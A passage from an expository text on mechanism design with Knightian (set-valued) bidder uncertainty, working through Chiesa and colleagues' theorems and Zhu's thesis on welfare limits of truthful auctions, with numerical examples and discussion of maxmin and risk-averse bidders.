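The way the designer measures inaccuracy also affects the groups. With the whole-number values and fractional δ of *Knightian Auctions*, candidate sets are narrow when values are low. Chiesa and colleagues compare the sets with midpoints *x* and *x* + 1. These overlap from (1 − δ)(*x* + 1) to (1 + δ)*x*, a stretch that is longer than 2, and so contains at least two whole numbers, whenever

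*x* > (3 − δ) / 2δ.

For δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 14.5, so from a midpoint of 15 upwards, the sets {14, 15, 16}, {15, 16, 17} and so on form one chain that runs to the highest possible value. At low values, a mechanism can still respond to some differences between reports. A bidder's set could be {5, 6} or {6, 7} but not {5, 6, 7}, so a posted price of 6 separates the reports below it from those above.

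### Several identical units

With *m* identical units, a valuation is a list of *m* amounts, one for each additional unit. Ann, from the earlier example, values her first unit at 10 and her second at 6, so her valuation is (10, 6). In the 2015 paper, Chiesa and colleagues assume that each unit is worth no more than the one before it. A candidate set now contains lists instead of single numbers.

Utility still has a simple form. Let *Q*ⱼ be the probability that a bidder wins at least *j* units, let θ(*j*) be her value for the *j*-th unit, and let *P* be her expected price. She gets the value θ(*j*) whenever she wins at least *j* units, so her expected utility is

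*Q*₁θ(1) + *Q*₂θ(2) + … + *Q*ₘθ(*m*) − *P*.

For one unit, this is the straight line from before. For two units, it is a plane above the set of possible valuations. Two different planes can meet along a line, so two shared valuations are no longer enough to guarantee the same outcome.

Suppose there are two units and a bidder's candidate set could be either of these:

- *K* = {(10, 8), (12, 10), (12, 6)}
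- *K′* = {(10, 8), (12, 10), (11, 11)}

If she reports *K*, the mechanism sells her one unit for 6. If she reports *K′*, it charges her 5 and tosses a coin to decide whether she gets both units or neither. Her expected utility is:

| True valuation | Report *K* | Report *K′* |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 8), in both sets | 4 | 4 |
| (12, 10), in both sets | 6 | 6 |
| (12, 6), only in *K* | 6 | 4 |
| (11, 11), only in *K′* | 5 | 6 |

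Truthful reporting is at least as good as misreporting in every row, although the two reports lead to different outcomes. The mechanism can respond because the two options differ in how well they suit a bidder who values a second unit less than the first. In both shared valuations, the second unit is worth exactly 2 less than the first, so prices can make the bidder indifferent between the options.

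Ruling this out requires the shared valuations to vary in enough ways. Each pair of valuations that two candidate sets have in common gives a difference, found by subtracting one from the other unit by unit. The sets are adjacent if these differences span *m* dimensions, meaning that scaling and adding them can produce any list of *m* numbers. In the example, the only differences are (2, 2) and its negative, which can produce (5, 5) but not (5, 0). If both sets also contained (12, 8), the differences would include (2, 0) as well, and the sets would be adjacent.

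For one unit, the new definition reduces to the old one, because any two different shared values have a non-zero difference, which can be scaled to any number. For *m* units, two sets need at least *m* + 1 valuations in common to be adjacent. Sets that allow each unit's value to vary separately meet the condition easily. For example, suppose one set contains all non-increasing valuations in which every unit is worth from 1 to 3, and the other contains all those in which every unit is worth from 2 to 4. With two units, the sets share (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 3), whose differences include (1, 0) and (0, 1).

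### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper applies to any truthful mechanism for *m* identical units and any collection of possible candidate sets whose inaccuracy is at most some positive δ. Under these conditions, if two of a bidder's possible sets are connected, then for any fixed reports from her opponents, reporting either set gives her the same probability of winning each number of units and the same expected price.

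The proof begins with two adjacent sets, *K* and *K′*. Her probabilities and expected price are *Q*ⱼ and *P* if she reports *K*, and *Q′*ⱼ and *P′* if she reports *K′*. Σ stands for a sum over the units *j* = 1 to *m*.

1. A bidder whose set is *K* must not gain by reporting *K′*. So for every valuation θ in *K*, Σ *Q*ⱼθ(*j*) − *P* ≥ Σ *Q′*ⱼθ(*j*) − *P′*.
2. A bidder whose set is *K′* must not gain by reporting *K*. So for every valuation θ′ in *K′*, Σ *Q′*ⱼθ′(*j*) − *P′* ≥ Σ *Q*ⱼθ′(*j*) − *P*.
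3. Choose any θ and θ′ that are in both sets, and add the two inequalities. Both prices appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves Σ (*Q*ⱼ − *Q′*ⱼ)(θ(*j*) − θ′(*j*)) ≥ 0.
4. Since both valuations are in both sets, θ and θ′ can change places. This reverses the sign of every difference θ(*j*) − θ′(*j*), so the same sum must also be at most zero. It is therefore exactly zero.
5. Let *a* be the list of differences *Q*ⱼ − *Q′*ⱼ. The sum in step 4 is the inner product of *a* and θ − θ′, which means that it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is zero for every pair of shared valuations.
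6. Because the sets are adjacent, scaling and adding the differences θ − θ′ can produce any list of *m* numbers, including *a* itself. The inner product of *a* with itself is therefore also zero. But this is a sum of squares, so every entry of *a* must be zero.
7. So *Q*ⱼ = *Q′*ⱼ for every *j*. The probability of winning exactly *j* units is *Q*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ₊₁ (or simply *Q*ₘ for all *m* units), so it is also the same for both reports. With these probabilities equal, the inequalities in steps 1 and 2 leave only *P* ≤ *P′* and *P′* ≤ *P*, so the expected prices are equal too.

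For sets that are connected but not adjacent, the same argument applies to each link in the chain. In the two-unit example above, the proof stops at step 5 because the list *a* = (1/2, −1/2) is nonzero but its inner product with (2, 2) is zero.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem holds even for mechanisms that use lotteries, because its proof works with probabilities of winning. It also holds when bidders are asked richer questions, because bidders in the theorem's mechanism already report their whole candidate sets, and the revelation principle extends the result to every mechanism with dominant strategies or an ex-post Nash equilibrium.

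Chiesa and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even if the designer knows δ and the list of possible candidate sets in advance. This knowledge lets the designer sort the reports into groups, but it doesn't remove any of the links between them.

The theorem also holds for any positive δ, however small, as long as the possible sets overlap. Suppose bidders know their values to within a dollar, and their possible sets are the dollar-wide intervals that start at every multiple of 50 cents. The chain from [0, 1] to [999,999, 1,000,000] has about two million links, but a bidder at the top still gets the same outcome as one at the bottom. If every bidder knows her value exactly, δ is zero and there are no links, so the second-price auction can use every report.

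Lopomo and colleagues prove a related result for a designer who offers contracts whose payments depend on a publicly observed event. If two types of agent share a rich enough set of beliefs about that event, a truthful mechanism must give them the same contract. The set is rich enough if any two contracts with the same expected cost under every shared belief also have the same cost whatever happens. This condition plays the same role as the spanning condition for units.

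In their auctions, where the shared beliefs are only about rivals, even slight imprecision can rule out an auction in which winners pay their own bids, but not the second-price auction. Chiesa and colleagues consider their theorem similar in spirit to an earlier version of this work, but find it unclear whether one could be derived more simply from the other.

The theorem limits how a bidder's report can affect her own outcome in a truthful mechanism, but the report can still affect everyone else's. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* includes a truthful mechanism in which Alice never receives anything, but her report changes the prices that Bob faces.

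A similar mechanism is possible when all of a bidder's candidate sets are connected. Suppose Alice, Bob and Cora are bidding for one item. If the midpoint of Alice's reported set is above 50, Bob gets the item for free, and otherwise Cora does. Alice has no reason to lie, since she gets nothing and pays nothing in either case, and Bob and Cora have no reason to lie because the mechanism ignores their reports. The allocation depends on Alice's report about her own value, which gives the seller no information about whether Bob or Cora values the item more.

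## Calculating the most welfare a truthful mechanism can guarantee

If a bidder's possible candidate sets are connected, her report cannot change her own chance of winning. The welfare loss is greatest when one bidder values the item far more than anyone else does, because a truthful mechanism cannot favour her for it. In *Knightian Auctions*, Chiesa and colleagues use this to derive a limit on the welfare a truthful mechanism can guarantee.

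Suppose ten bidders have whole-number values of up to 1,000, with a fractional inaccuracy of δ = 0.1. Take any truthful mechanism.

1. Let every bidder report {14, 15, 16}. The ten probabilities of winning add up to at most 1, so at least one bidder wins with a probability of at most 1/10. Call her Ann.
2. Change Ann's set to {15, 16, 17} and leave the other nine as they are. Her old and new sets have two values in common, so her probability of winning stays the same.
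3. Keep raising Ann's set in this way until it runs from 900 to 1,000. She still wins with a probability of at most 1/10.
4. Let Ann's true value be 1,000 and everyone else's 15. Expected welfare is then at most 1,000/10 + 15 × 9/10 = 113.5.

Giving the item to Ann would produce welfare of 1,000, so the mechanism gets about 11 per cent of the maximum. Ann's report may still affect which of the other nine bidders wins, but they all value the item at 15, so welfare is the same whichever of them gets it.

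The general proof has the same steps. With *n* bidders and values up to *B*, let

*c* = ⌊(3 − δ) / (2δ)⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The sets with midpoints *c*, *c* + 1 and so on up to *B* form a chain. If every bidder starts with a midpoint of *c* and the least likely winner moves up to *B*, expected welfare is at most

*B*/*n* + *c*(*n* − 1)/*n*,

while the maximum is *B*. Dividing by *B* and rounding (*n* − 1)/*n* up to 1 gives the theorem. No truthful mechanism can guarantee a larger fraction of the maximum social welfare than

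1/*n* + (⌊(3 − δ) / (2δ)⌋ + 1) / *B*.

The theorem requires *B* > (3 − δ)/(2δ), since otherwise *c* would exceed the highest possible value. The limit applies to every dominant-strategy mechanism, with or without lotteries, by the revelation principle.

In the example, *c* is 15 and the limit is 0.1 + 0.015 = 0.115. Chiesa and colleagues mention that one might have hoped for a fraction such as 1 − δ, 1 − 3δ or (1 − δ)². Here these would be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.81.

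The limit falls as the number of bidders grows, from 0.515 with two bidders to 0.025 with a hundred. The seller cannot avoid this by admitting fewer bidders, because the bidder with the highest value may be among those excluded.

### How much the proof relies on the adversary

The adversary's choice of true values hardly affects this worst-case result, so the result does not depend on a very unlikely combination of values. If Ann's true value is 900 instead of 1,000 and the others' is 16 instead of 15, expected welfare is at most 104.4 out of 900, or 11.6 per cent. No other combination of values from the bidders' sets allows a higher percentage.

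The adversary can also choose the high bidder at random, without knowing which bidder is least likely to win. Suppose each of the ten bidders is equally likely to be the one with the high set, and the other nine have the set {14, 15, 16}. The high bidder wins with the same probability as if all ten had reported {14, 15, 16}. In that case the ten bidders' winning probabilities add up to at most 1, so a randomly chosen high bidder wins with probability at most 1/10. A truthful mechanism therefore does badly on average in any auction where one randomly chosen bidder has a much higher value than the rest.

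The proof requires every set in the chain to be possible and the highest value to be much larger than the others. When all ten bidders have the set from 90 to 110, for example, choosing the winner at random still achieves at least 82 per cent of the maximum welfare, as in the earlier case of two bidders.

### How the limit depends on δ and *B*

The table shows the limit for ten bidders:

| δ | *B* | (3 − δ)/(2δ) | Limit on the guarantee |
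|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.103 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 14.5 | 0.115 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 149.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,499.5 | No conclusion |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,499.5 | 0.115 |

The theorem does not apply to the fourth row because 1,499.5 is greater than *B*, and a truthful mechanism can do very well there. A bidder's set cannot contain three consecutive whole numbers, since even {998, 999, 1000} has an inaccuracy of 2/1,998, just over 0.001. Each set therefore contains one value or two consecutive values, and of any two different sets, one lies entirely at or below the other.

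This allows the seller to give the item to the bidder whose set has the highest midpoint. The winner pays the lowest midpoint that would still have won, rounded down to a whole number. Suppose the strongest rival reports {600, 601} and wins ties. A bidder then needs a midpoint of at least 601 to win, so the price is 601. A bidder with the set {601, 602} is happy to win at that price, and one with the set {600, 601} is happy to lose, so neither has a reason to lie.

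The lowest set of two values a bidder can have is {500, 501}. In the worst case, two bidders both have this set, and the winner's true value is 500 while the loser's is 501. The mechanism therefore guarantees 99.8 per cent of the maximum welfare.

The last row of the table has the same δ but a limit of only 0.115. The two rows could describe the same item, with values in whole dollars in one and whole cents in the other. A bidder who knows her value to within 0.1 per cent of $800 places it between $799.20 and $800.80. Her only candidate in whole dollars is $800, but in cents she has 161 candidates, and her set overlaps heavily with its neighbours.

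For small δ, *c* is roughly 1.5/δ, so the second term of the limit is roughly 1.5/(δ*B*). The product δ*B* is half the width of the widest sets, measured in the smallest unit by which values can differ. The limit is close to 1/*n* when these sets contain many possible values, but weak when they contain only a few.

This also corrects an example in *Mechanism Design with Approximate Valuations*, in which Chiesa and colleagues consider a bidder who knows her value to within 0.001 per cent and give 2,000 as a sufficient range of valuations for their conclusion. But for this bidder δ = 0.00001, and the formula applies only once *B* reaches 150,000. If values are whole numbers up to 2,000, she knows hers exactly. A range of 2,000 would satisfy the theorem's condition for δ = 0.001, though the limit would then still be 0.85 for ten bidders.

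### The jump at δ = 0

If bidders know their values exactly, the second-price auction guarantees the full maximum. What happens when they know them almost exactly depends on which quantity changes while the other stays fixed:

- Keep *B* at 1,000 and let δ shrink. Once δ is below 1/1,999, even the set {999, 1000} is too wide. Every bidder then knows her value exactly, and the guarantee is 1.
- Keep δ at 0.001 and let *B* grow. The number *c* stays at 1,500, so *c*/*B* shrinks towards zero and the limit approaches 1/*n*.

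A small inaccuracy can therefore ruin truthful mechanisms or be harmless, depending on δ and *B*. Chiesa and colleagues argue that *B* should be large because it has to be an upper bound on every bidder's value. They also argue that δ should not depend on how large the values are, since it measures how well bidders know them. On this view, the relevant case is a fixed δ and a large *B*.

The jump is sharpest when values can be any amount of money, with no smallest unit. For every positive δ, a chain of overlapping sets then connects an amount arbitrarily close to zero to *B*. The limit is 1/*n* for every positive δ and every *B*, and 1 at δ = 0.

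There is no gradual decline because a smaller δ only makes the chain longer, and long chains are as restrictive as short ones. Suppose a seller pays for surveys that reduce the bidders' inaccuracy from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If values have no smallest unit, the best guarantee that a truthful mechanism can offer stays the same.

### Random assignment as a benchmark

If the seller gives the item to a random bidder, expected welfare is the average of the bidders' true values. If the highest value is *v*, the average is at least *v*/*n*, because no value is negative. The guarantee is exactly 1/*n*, since all the other bidders might value the item at zero.

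With ten bidders, δ = 0.1 and *B* = 1,000, the best guarantee therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.115. Chiesa and colleagues conclude that no truthful mechanism can guarantee much more welfare than this naive one. Favouring some bidders would make the guarantee worse. For example, a bidder who always gets the item may value it at zero while another values it at 1,000.

A seller can still gain a little by using what bidders know about low values. With δ = 0.1, no possible set contains values on both sides of 9, because even the narrowest such set, {8, 10}, would have an inaccuracy of 2/18, or about 0.11. The seller can therefore identify the bidders whose candidate values are all at least 9, with at least one above 9. If there are two or more such bidders, the seller gives the item to one of them at random and charges her 9. Otherwise, the bidder with the highest midpoint wins and pays the price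 set by the midpoint rule.

This mechanism is truthful because every price that separates two reports lies at the boundary between their sets. When no bidder is in the high group, it achieves at least five sixths of the maximum welfare. Its worst case overall occurs when one bidder has a value of 1,000 and nine have a value of 9, where expected welfare is (1,000 + 81)/10 = 108.1.

The guarantee is therefore 0.1081 instead of 0.1, and no truthful mechanism can do better. The earlier proof shows this if we start with {9, 10, 11} instead of {14, 15, 16}, which δ = 0.1 also allows. We raise Ann's set to the top as before and let the other nine bidders have a true value of 9. Expected welfare is again at most 108.1. In this example, the seller can therefore gain at most 0.81 percentage points from the bidders' reports.

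### When the inaccuracy is a sum of money

*Knightian Auctions* states the limit for fractional inaccuracy, but Chiesa and colleagues note that their theorems also hold when a set's width combines a fraction of the value with a fixed amount. Their 2015 paper gives an example in which the width is fixed at 2. A bidder's candidate set can be any of the intervals [0, 2], [1, 3], [2, 4] and so on up to [*B*, *B* + 2].

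Take four bidders and *B* = 100. When all four report [0, 2], at least one of them, say Ann, wins with a probability of at most 1/4. The chain leads from [0, 2] to [100, 102], so she wins no more often when she reports [100, 102] and the others still report [0, 2]. Her value is at most 102 and theirs is at most 2, so expected welfare is at most

102/4 + 2 × 3/4 = 27.

Giving the item to Ann would achieve welfare of at least 100. For any *n* and *B*, the same calculation gives expected welfare of at most *B*/*n* + 2, while the maximum possible welfare is at least *B*, as Chiesa and colleagues report.

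Ann should clearly get the item in this example, because her lowest candidate value is 50 times the others' highest, and the seller can see this from the truthful reports. The welfare loss comes entirely from the need to keep the reports truthful; if the seller could simply act on them, uncertainty about values would cause none. If the mechanism gave Ann the item for certain when she reports [100, 102], it would also have to give it to her when she reports [99, 101], and so on down to [0, 2]. It can do this for one bidder but not for all four.

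The welfare loss in money has no upper limit. With *B* = 100, it is at least 73.50, which is three quarters of the smallest possible difference between Ann's value and another bidder's. With *B* = 1,000, it is at least 748.50, although every bidder is still unsure by only 2.

The fraction does not change if the seller has several identical units. Suppose there are three units, and each bidder values every unit at somewhere from 0 to 2. Between them, the four bidders can expect at most three units, so at least one of them expects no more than 3/4 of a unit. Now raise her set step by step until she values every unit at somewhere from 100 to 102. These sets are connected, so she still expects no more than 3/4 of a unit. Expected welfare is at most

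102 × 3/4 + 2 × 9/4 = 81,

when giving her all three units would achieve at least 300. This is three times the single-item calculation.

The seller can still guarantee 1/*n* of the maximum welfare in expectation by giving all the units to one random bidder. Each bidder values the full supply at least as much as what she would receive in the best allocation. Since she gets the full supply with probability 1/*n*, expected welfare is at least 1/*n* of the maximum.

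### Different items

When the items differ, the seller has to find the right bundle for each bidder as well as the right bidders. In *Mechanism Design with Approximate Types*, a master's thesis that Micali supervised, Zhu (2012) found that the limit can then be far lower than 1/*n*.

Zhu uses the same unrestricted valuations of bundles as Chiesa and colleagues in their 2014 paper, but measures the inaccuracy of each bundle's value as a fraction of that value. A bidder's set might run from 90 to 110 for one bundle and from 9 to 11 for another. The model does not require a bundle's value to be related to the values of its items.

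The theorem covers any number of bidders *n*, any number of items *m* and any δ between 0 and 1. If values can be large enough, no truthful mechanism can guarantee a fraction of the maximum social welfare noticeably greater than

1 / (*n* × 2^(*m* − 1)).

For one item, the limit is 1/*n*, and each further item halves it. With four bidders, it is 1/4 for one item, 1/8 for two items and 1/2,048 for ten. When values are whole numbers up to *B*, the limit also has a small extra term that shrinks towards zero as *B* grows, as in the single-item theorem.

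The proof is easiest to follow with two bidders, Ann and Beth, and two items, a piano and a sofa. Let δ be 0.1 again.

1. Let both bidders report a set from 14 to 16 for each of the three bundles: the piano alone, the sofa alone, and both together.
2. The piano can go to only one bidder, either alone or with the sofa. There are four ways in which this can happen: Ann gets only the piano, Ann gets both items, Beth gets only the piano, or Beth gets both items. At most one of them can happen at a time, so at least one has a probability of no more than 1/4. Suppose that this is Ann getting only the piano.
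3. Raise Ann's set for the piano alone, one step at a time, until it runs from 900 to 1,000. Leave her sets for the other two bundles at 14 to 16.
4. At each step, compare pairs of Ann's valuations that differ only in what she would pay for the piano alone. All the other terms cancel, and what is left is the single-item argument. Her probability of getting exactly the piano therefore stays at no more than 1/4.
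5. Let the piano alone be worth 1,000 to Ann, and let every other bundle be worth 15 to either bidder. Expected welfare is at most 250 from Ann getting only the piano, plus at most 15 for each bidder from other bundles, which makes 280.

The best allocation gives the piano to Ann and the sofa to Beth, for a welfare of 1,015. With *m* items, 2^(*m* − 1) bundles contain the piano. Any of the *n* bidders might receive any of these bundles, so there are *n* × 2^(*m* − 1) possible outcomes, and at most one can happen. The least likely outcome therefore has a probability of at most 1/(*n* × 2^(*m* − 1)), and the adversary assigns the high value to that bidder and bundle.

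Zhu also considers a mechanism that gives a random non-empty bundle to a random bidder and leaves the other items unsold. It guarantees 1/(*n*(2^*m* − 1)), which is a little more than half the limit.

With at least two bidders, the seller can reach the limit by giving away the remaining items too. The seller tosses a coin for each item to put it in one of two piles, then gives the piles to two different bidders chosen at random. Any given bundle has a 1/2^*m* chance of being the first pile and the same chance of being the second. Each bidder has a 1/*n* chance of receiving each pile, so she gets that bundle with probability 2/(*n* × 2^*m*), which equals 1/(*n* × 2^(*m* − 1)). Each bidder therefore has this chance of getting her bundle from the best allocation, so the mechanism guarantees that fraction of the maximum welfare.

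### When a larger bundle is never worth less

The exponentially small limit depends on an unusual valuation in the example, where Ann values the piano alone at 1,000 but the piano and sofa together at only 15. This could happen if she had room for only one of them and would have to pay a great deal to get rid of the other. Zhu's model allows such valuations, but models of auctions for different items usually assume that a larger bundle is never worth less than a smaller one, because an owner can often leave an unwanted item unused.

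Under the usual assumption, the seller can give all the items to one random bidder. Let *A*ᵢ be the bundle that bidder *i* would receive in the best allocation. She values the whole collection at least as much as *A*ᵢ, so

expected welfare = (1/*n*) × (the sum of the bidders' values for the whole collection)

≥ (1/*n*) × (the sum of their values for the bundles *A*ᵢ)

= (1/*n*) × (the maximum social welfare).

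The mechanism ignores all reports, so it is truthful no matter how wide the candidate sets are. With four bidders and ten items, it guarantees 1/4 of the maximum welfare, 512 times Zhu's limit.

The assumption makes the same difference in the example with Ann and Beth. If the piano alone is worth 1,000 to Ann, both items together must be worth at least 1,000 to her. Giving everything to a random bidder then achieves welfare of at least 500 on average. In Zhu's example, the same mechanism achieves only 15, because whoever wins gets the sofa along with the piano.

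Step 3 of the proof fails if larger bundles are never worth less, because the adversary then cannot raise Ann's values for the piano alone to between 900 and 1,000 and leave her values for both items at 14 to 16. The exponentially small fraction holds only if additional items can reduce a bundle's value, although the abstract of Zhu's thesis describes it as a result about auctions of multiple goods in general.

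A truthful mechanism still cannot guarantee more than about 1/*n* under the usual assumption that larger bundles are never worth less. Suppose each bidder values any bundle containing the piano as much as the piano alone, and any other bundle at zero. These values satisfy the assumption, and the other items do not matter, so the single-item limit applies. Randomly assigning the whole collection is therefore nearly the best a truthful mechanism can do, whatever the number of items.

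When extra items can be harmful, the seller might let a random bidder choose her favorite bundle for free. If bidders know their valuations exactly, this is truthful and again guarantees 1/*n*, because the winner values her chosen bundle at least as much as the one she would receive in the best allocation.

With candidate sets, Ann may not know which bundle she likes best. If she thinks each bundle is worth between 14 and 16, the piano might be worth 16 and the sofa 14, or the other way round. She then has no dominant choice, so the mechanism no longer meets the condition in Zhu's theorem. The mechanism would work well in the case the proof constructs, where the piano alone is clearly Ann's best choice. But a dominant-strategy mechanism has to give her a dominant choice for every candidate set she might have, including the low sets at the start of the chain.

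## Checking whether the assumptions behind the limit hold

The limit of about 1/*n* for a single item depends on two assumptions about bidders. Their possible candidate sets must form a chain from low values to high ones, and they must be unable to rank two options when each is better under some candidate. A dominant-strategy auction can do much better if either assumption fails.

### Candidate sets with gaps between them

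Chiesa and colleagues give an example in which no bidder knows her value exactly, but a dominant-strategy auction still achieves the maximum social welfare. There are *n* bidders, and bidder *i*'s candidate set is [*kn* + *i*, *kn* + *i* + 1/3] for some whole number *k*. With three bidders, some of the possible sets are:

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | [4, 4⅓] | [7, 7⅓] | [10, 10⅓] |
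| Bidder 2 | [5, 5⅓] | [8, 8⅓] | [11, 11⅓] |
| Bidder 3 | [6, 6⅓] | [9, 9⅓] | [12, 12⅓] |

The seller runs a second-price auction in which each bidder may bid only the lower end of one of her own possible sets. Suppose bidder 1's set is [7, 7⅓]. If the highest rival bid is 6 or less, a bid of 7 wins at a price below every value in her set. If the highest rival bid is 8 or more, she loses, but winning would have cost her more than any value in her set. The price can never fall inside her set, so bidding 7 is dominant. The winner also has the highest true value, because no two sets in the table overlap.

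The mechanism can respond to a bidder's report because there are gaps between her own possible sets, and gaps between different bidders' sets matter less. Suppose instead that everyone's set is a third of a dollar wide and starts at a multiple of 10, so that two bidders may both have the set [20, 20⅓]. The seller can accept only multiples of 10 as bids, let bidder 1 win ties, and charge the winner the lowest permitted bid that would still have won. If both bid 20, bidder 1 wins and pays 20. Bidder 2 would have had to bid and pay 30 to win, so she prefers to lose. This auction is still truthful, and its welfare is never more than a third of a dollar below the maximum.

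A seller cannot create such gaps just by restricting the bids. Suppose bidder 1 may still bid only 4, 7, 10 and so on, but her set of possible values runs from 5.8 to about 6.13. If the highest rival bid is 6, bidding 7 could gain her about 0.13 or lose her 0.20, while bidding 4 gives her nothing, so she has no dominant bid.

The revelation principle extends this to any restriction on reports. If every bidder has a dominant strategy among the permitted reports, there is a truthful auction with the same outcomes, and it must give a bidder the same outcome for connected sets. In the first example, nine more possible sets for bidder 1, each a third wide and starting at 4.3, 4.6 and so on up to 6.7, would connect [4, 4⅓] to [7, 7⅓], so she would have to get the same outcome with either set, whatever bids the seller allowed.

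The range of beliefs bidders might hold therefore has to contain the gaps, and the seller has to know where they are. This is plausible when bidders fall into distinct types, like the hobbyists and dealers who buy old cameras, but less plausible for the firm bidding on a solar licence, whose estimates could take almost any value.

### Bidders who judge by the worst candidate

Under the maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, a bidder values each option at its lowest expected utility. Her preferences are therefore complete, meaning that she can rank any two options.

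If her candidate set is {4, 7, 21}, winning at a price *p* is worth 4 − *p* to her in the worst case, just as if she knew her value was 4. So 4 is her dominant bid in the second-price auction.

With several units, the worst candidate may depend on how many units she wins. Chiesa and colleagues use the candidate set {(78, 60), (80, 50)}:

| Units won | Value under (78, 60) | Value under (80, 50) | Worst case |
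|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 80 | 78 |
| 2 | 138 | 130 | 130 |

The second unit adds 130 − 78 = 52 in the worst case, so the bidder compares outcomes as if her valuation were (78, 52). Reporting (78, 52) is her dominant strategy in the Vickrey mechanism, although neither candidate valuation gives the second unit a value of 52.

The report (78, 52) is the bidder's best single report, but a random one can sometimes do better. Suppose she has one rival, who reports (52, 10), so that one unit costs her 10 and two cost her 62. Her worst-case utility is 68 whether she wins one unit or two. If she tosses a coin between a report that wins one unit and a report that wins two, her expected utility is 72 under the first candidate and 69 under the second, so her worst case rises to 69. The coin toss helps because winning one unit is better under one candidate and winning two is better under the other.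 With a single item, randomizing doesn't help, because the lowest candidate is the worst case whatever her chance of winning.

The limit of about 1/*n* does not apply to maxmin bidders. For one item, a bidder with the set [8, 12] acts as if her value were 8, and a bidder with the set [10, 14] acts as if hers were 10. The seller can therefore favour the second bidder, as when bidders know their values exactly.

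Some welfare is still lost because bidders report their worst case. Suppose Ann's value could be anything from 50 to 150 and Beth knows that hers is 51. Ann bids 50, and Beth wins. If Ann's true value is 150, welfare is 51, which is 34 per cent of the maximum of 150.

It cannot get much worse than this when the fractional inaccuracy is 0.5, as it is here. The winner's true value is at least her own bid, which is at least the bid of any loser. A loser's bid is her lowest candidate, which is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times her highest. The second-price auction therefore guarantees

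(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

of the maximum welfare, which is 82 per cent for δ = 0.1 and 33 per cent for δ = 0.5. If δ is a sum of money, the same argument shows that welfare falls short by at most δ.

With two bidders, random assignment guarantees half of the maximum welfare, which is more than the second-price auction with maxmin bidders guarantees once the fractional δ exceeds 1/3. But random assignment's guarantee shrinks as more bidders join, while the second-price auction's does not.

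The maxmin rule is only one way to reduce a candidate set to a single number. In *Knightian Auctions*, Chiesa and colleagues mention others, including the average. A bidder who averaged 4, 7 and 21 would bid 10.67, and that bid would be dominant for her.

### Bidders with a single distribution

A risk-neutral bidder who knows the single distribution her value is drawn from bids its mean. If the item is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120 to Ann, and Beth knows her value is 99, Ann bids 100, wins and pays 99.

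Half the time, Ann's true value turns out to be 80 and Beth should have had the item. Welfare averages 100, while a seller who could see Ann's true value in advance would achieve an average of (99 + 120)/2 = 109.5. No auction can make up this difference, because nobody knows Ann's true value when the bidders report. The second-price auction achieves the highest expected welfare possible given what the bidders know.

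Risk aversion changes the bid. Suppose Ann minds losing a dollar twice as much as she likes gaining one. At a price *r* between 80 and 120, her expected utility from winning is

½(120 − *r*) − ½ × 2(*r* − 80),

which is zero at *r* = 93.33. She wants to win at any lower price and lose at any higher one, so bidding 93.33 is dominant. But Beth now wins with her bid of 99, although Ann's expected value is higher.

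With several units, a risk-averse bidder may have no dominant strategy. Suppose there are two units. Ann's first unit is certainly worth 20 to her, and her second is worth 20 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. Her only rival bids 14 for a first unit.

- If the rival bids 0 for a second unit, one unit costs Ann nothing and two cost her 14. She prefers two, with an expected utility of 21 compared with 20.
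- If the rival bids 12 for a second unit, one unit costs Ann 12 and two cost her 26. She prefers one, with an expected utility of 8 compared with 7.5, because with two she might end up losing 6.

Ann wins the second unit if she bids more than 14 for it and loses it if she bids less, so no bid is right in both cases.

Risk aversion does not help a bidder with several distributions either. The three experts described earlier gave a risk-neutral bidder the candidate set {90, 100, 110}. If she minds losses twice as much as she likes gains, the highest prices she would pay on their advice are 93.33, 84 and 110. The experts now disagree at every price between 84 and 110, rather than only between 90 and 110. But the proof that connected reports have the same outcome does not cover her case, because it assumes that utility is linear in value.

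### The dispute over incomplete preferences

According to Hill (2018), some economists defend incomplete preferences as psychologically realistic, while others argue that a rational person need not be able to rank every pair of options. Hill also notes that incomplete preferences have helped economists model people's tendency to stick with the status quo.

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) summarises the theorem on which Bewley's case rests. A person who satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility except the one Bewley dropped behaves as if she had a set of probability distributions and preferred one option to another only when it gave higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Her preferences therefore determine the set, which contains a single distribution if she can rank every pair of options. Chiesa and colleagues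 report Bewley's objection that maxmin preferences do not produce "the sorts of economic behavior which make Knightian behavior interesting".

However, a bidder has to submit some bid, whether or not she can justify it. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, accept both points and give each person two sets of preferences. A choice is objectively rational if she can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. Her objective preferences are incomplete and follow Bewley's unanimity rule, while her subjective preferences are complete and determine what she does.

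At a price of 8, the bidder with the candidate set {4, 7, 21} cannot prove that buying is better than not buying, or the reverse, but she must choose. Gilboa and colleagues show that her choices will follow the maxmin rule if she satisfies some standard axioms and two further conditions. The first is that she never goes against a preference she can prove. The second, which they call caution, is that she takes a certain outcome over an uncertain one unless she can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good. She therefore refuses to buy at any price above 4, including 8.

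They concede that caution is a demanding condition and that critics have often called worst-case evaluation unreasonable. A less cautious bidder might consider only some of the distributions in her set, or just one, and would then bid some other number from 4 to 21.

The seller does not need to know how a bidder arrives at this number. Once each bidder has settled on one, bidding it is her dominant strategy in a second-price auction of a single item, and her bid can be wrong by at most the width of her candidate set. The limit of about 1/*n* therefore applies when the seller wants a mechanism with a best report for bidders who have not settled on a number. This aim is reasonable if the bidder is a board whose members disagree, but harder to defend for a single buyer who has to write down a bid anyway.

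### The dispute over worst cases

Critics can also object that the welfare guarantee covers every combination of candidate sets, including very unusual ones. With ten bidders, the limit of about 10 per cent comes from cases where one bidder's value is far above everyone else's.

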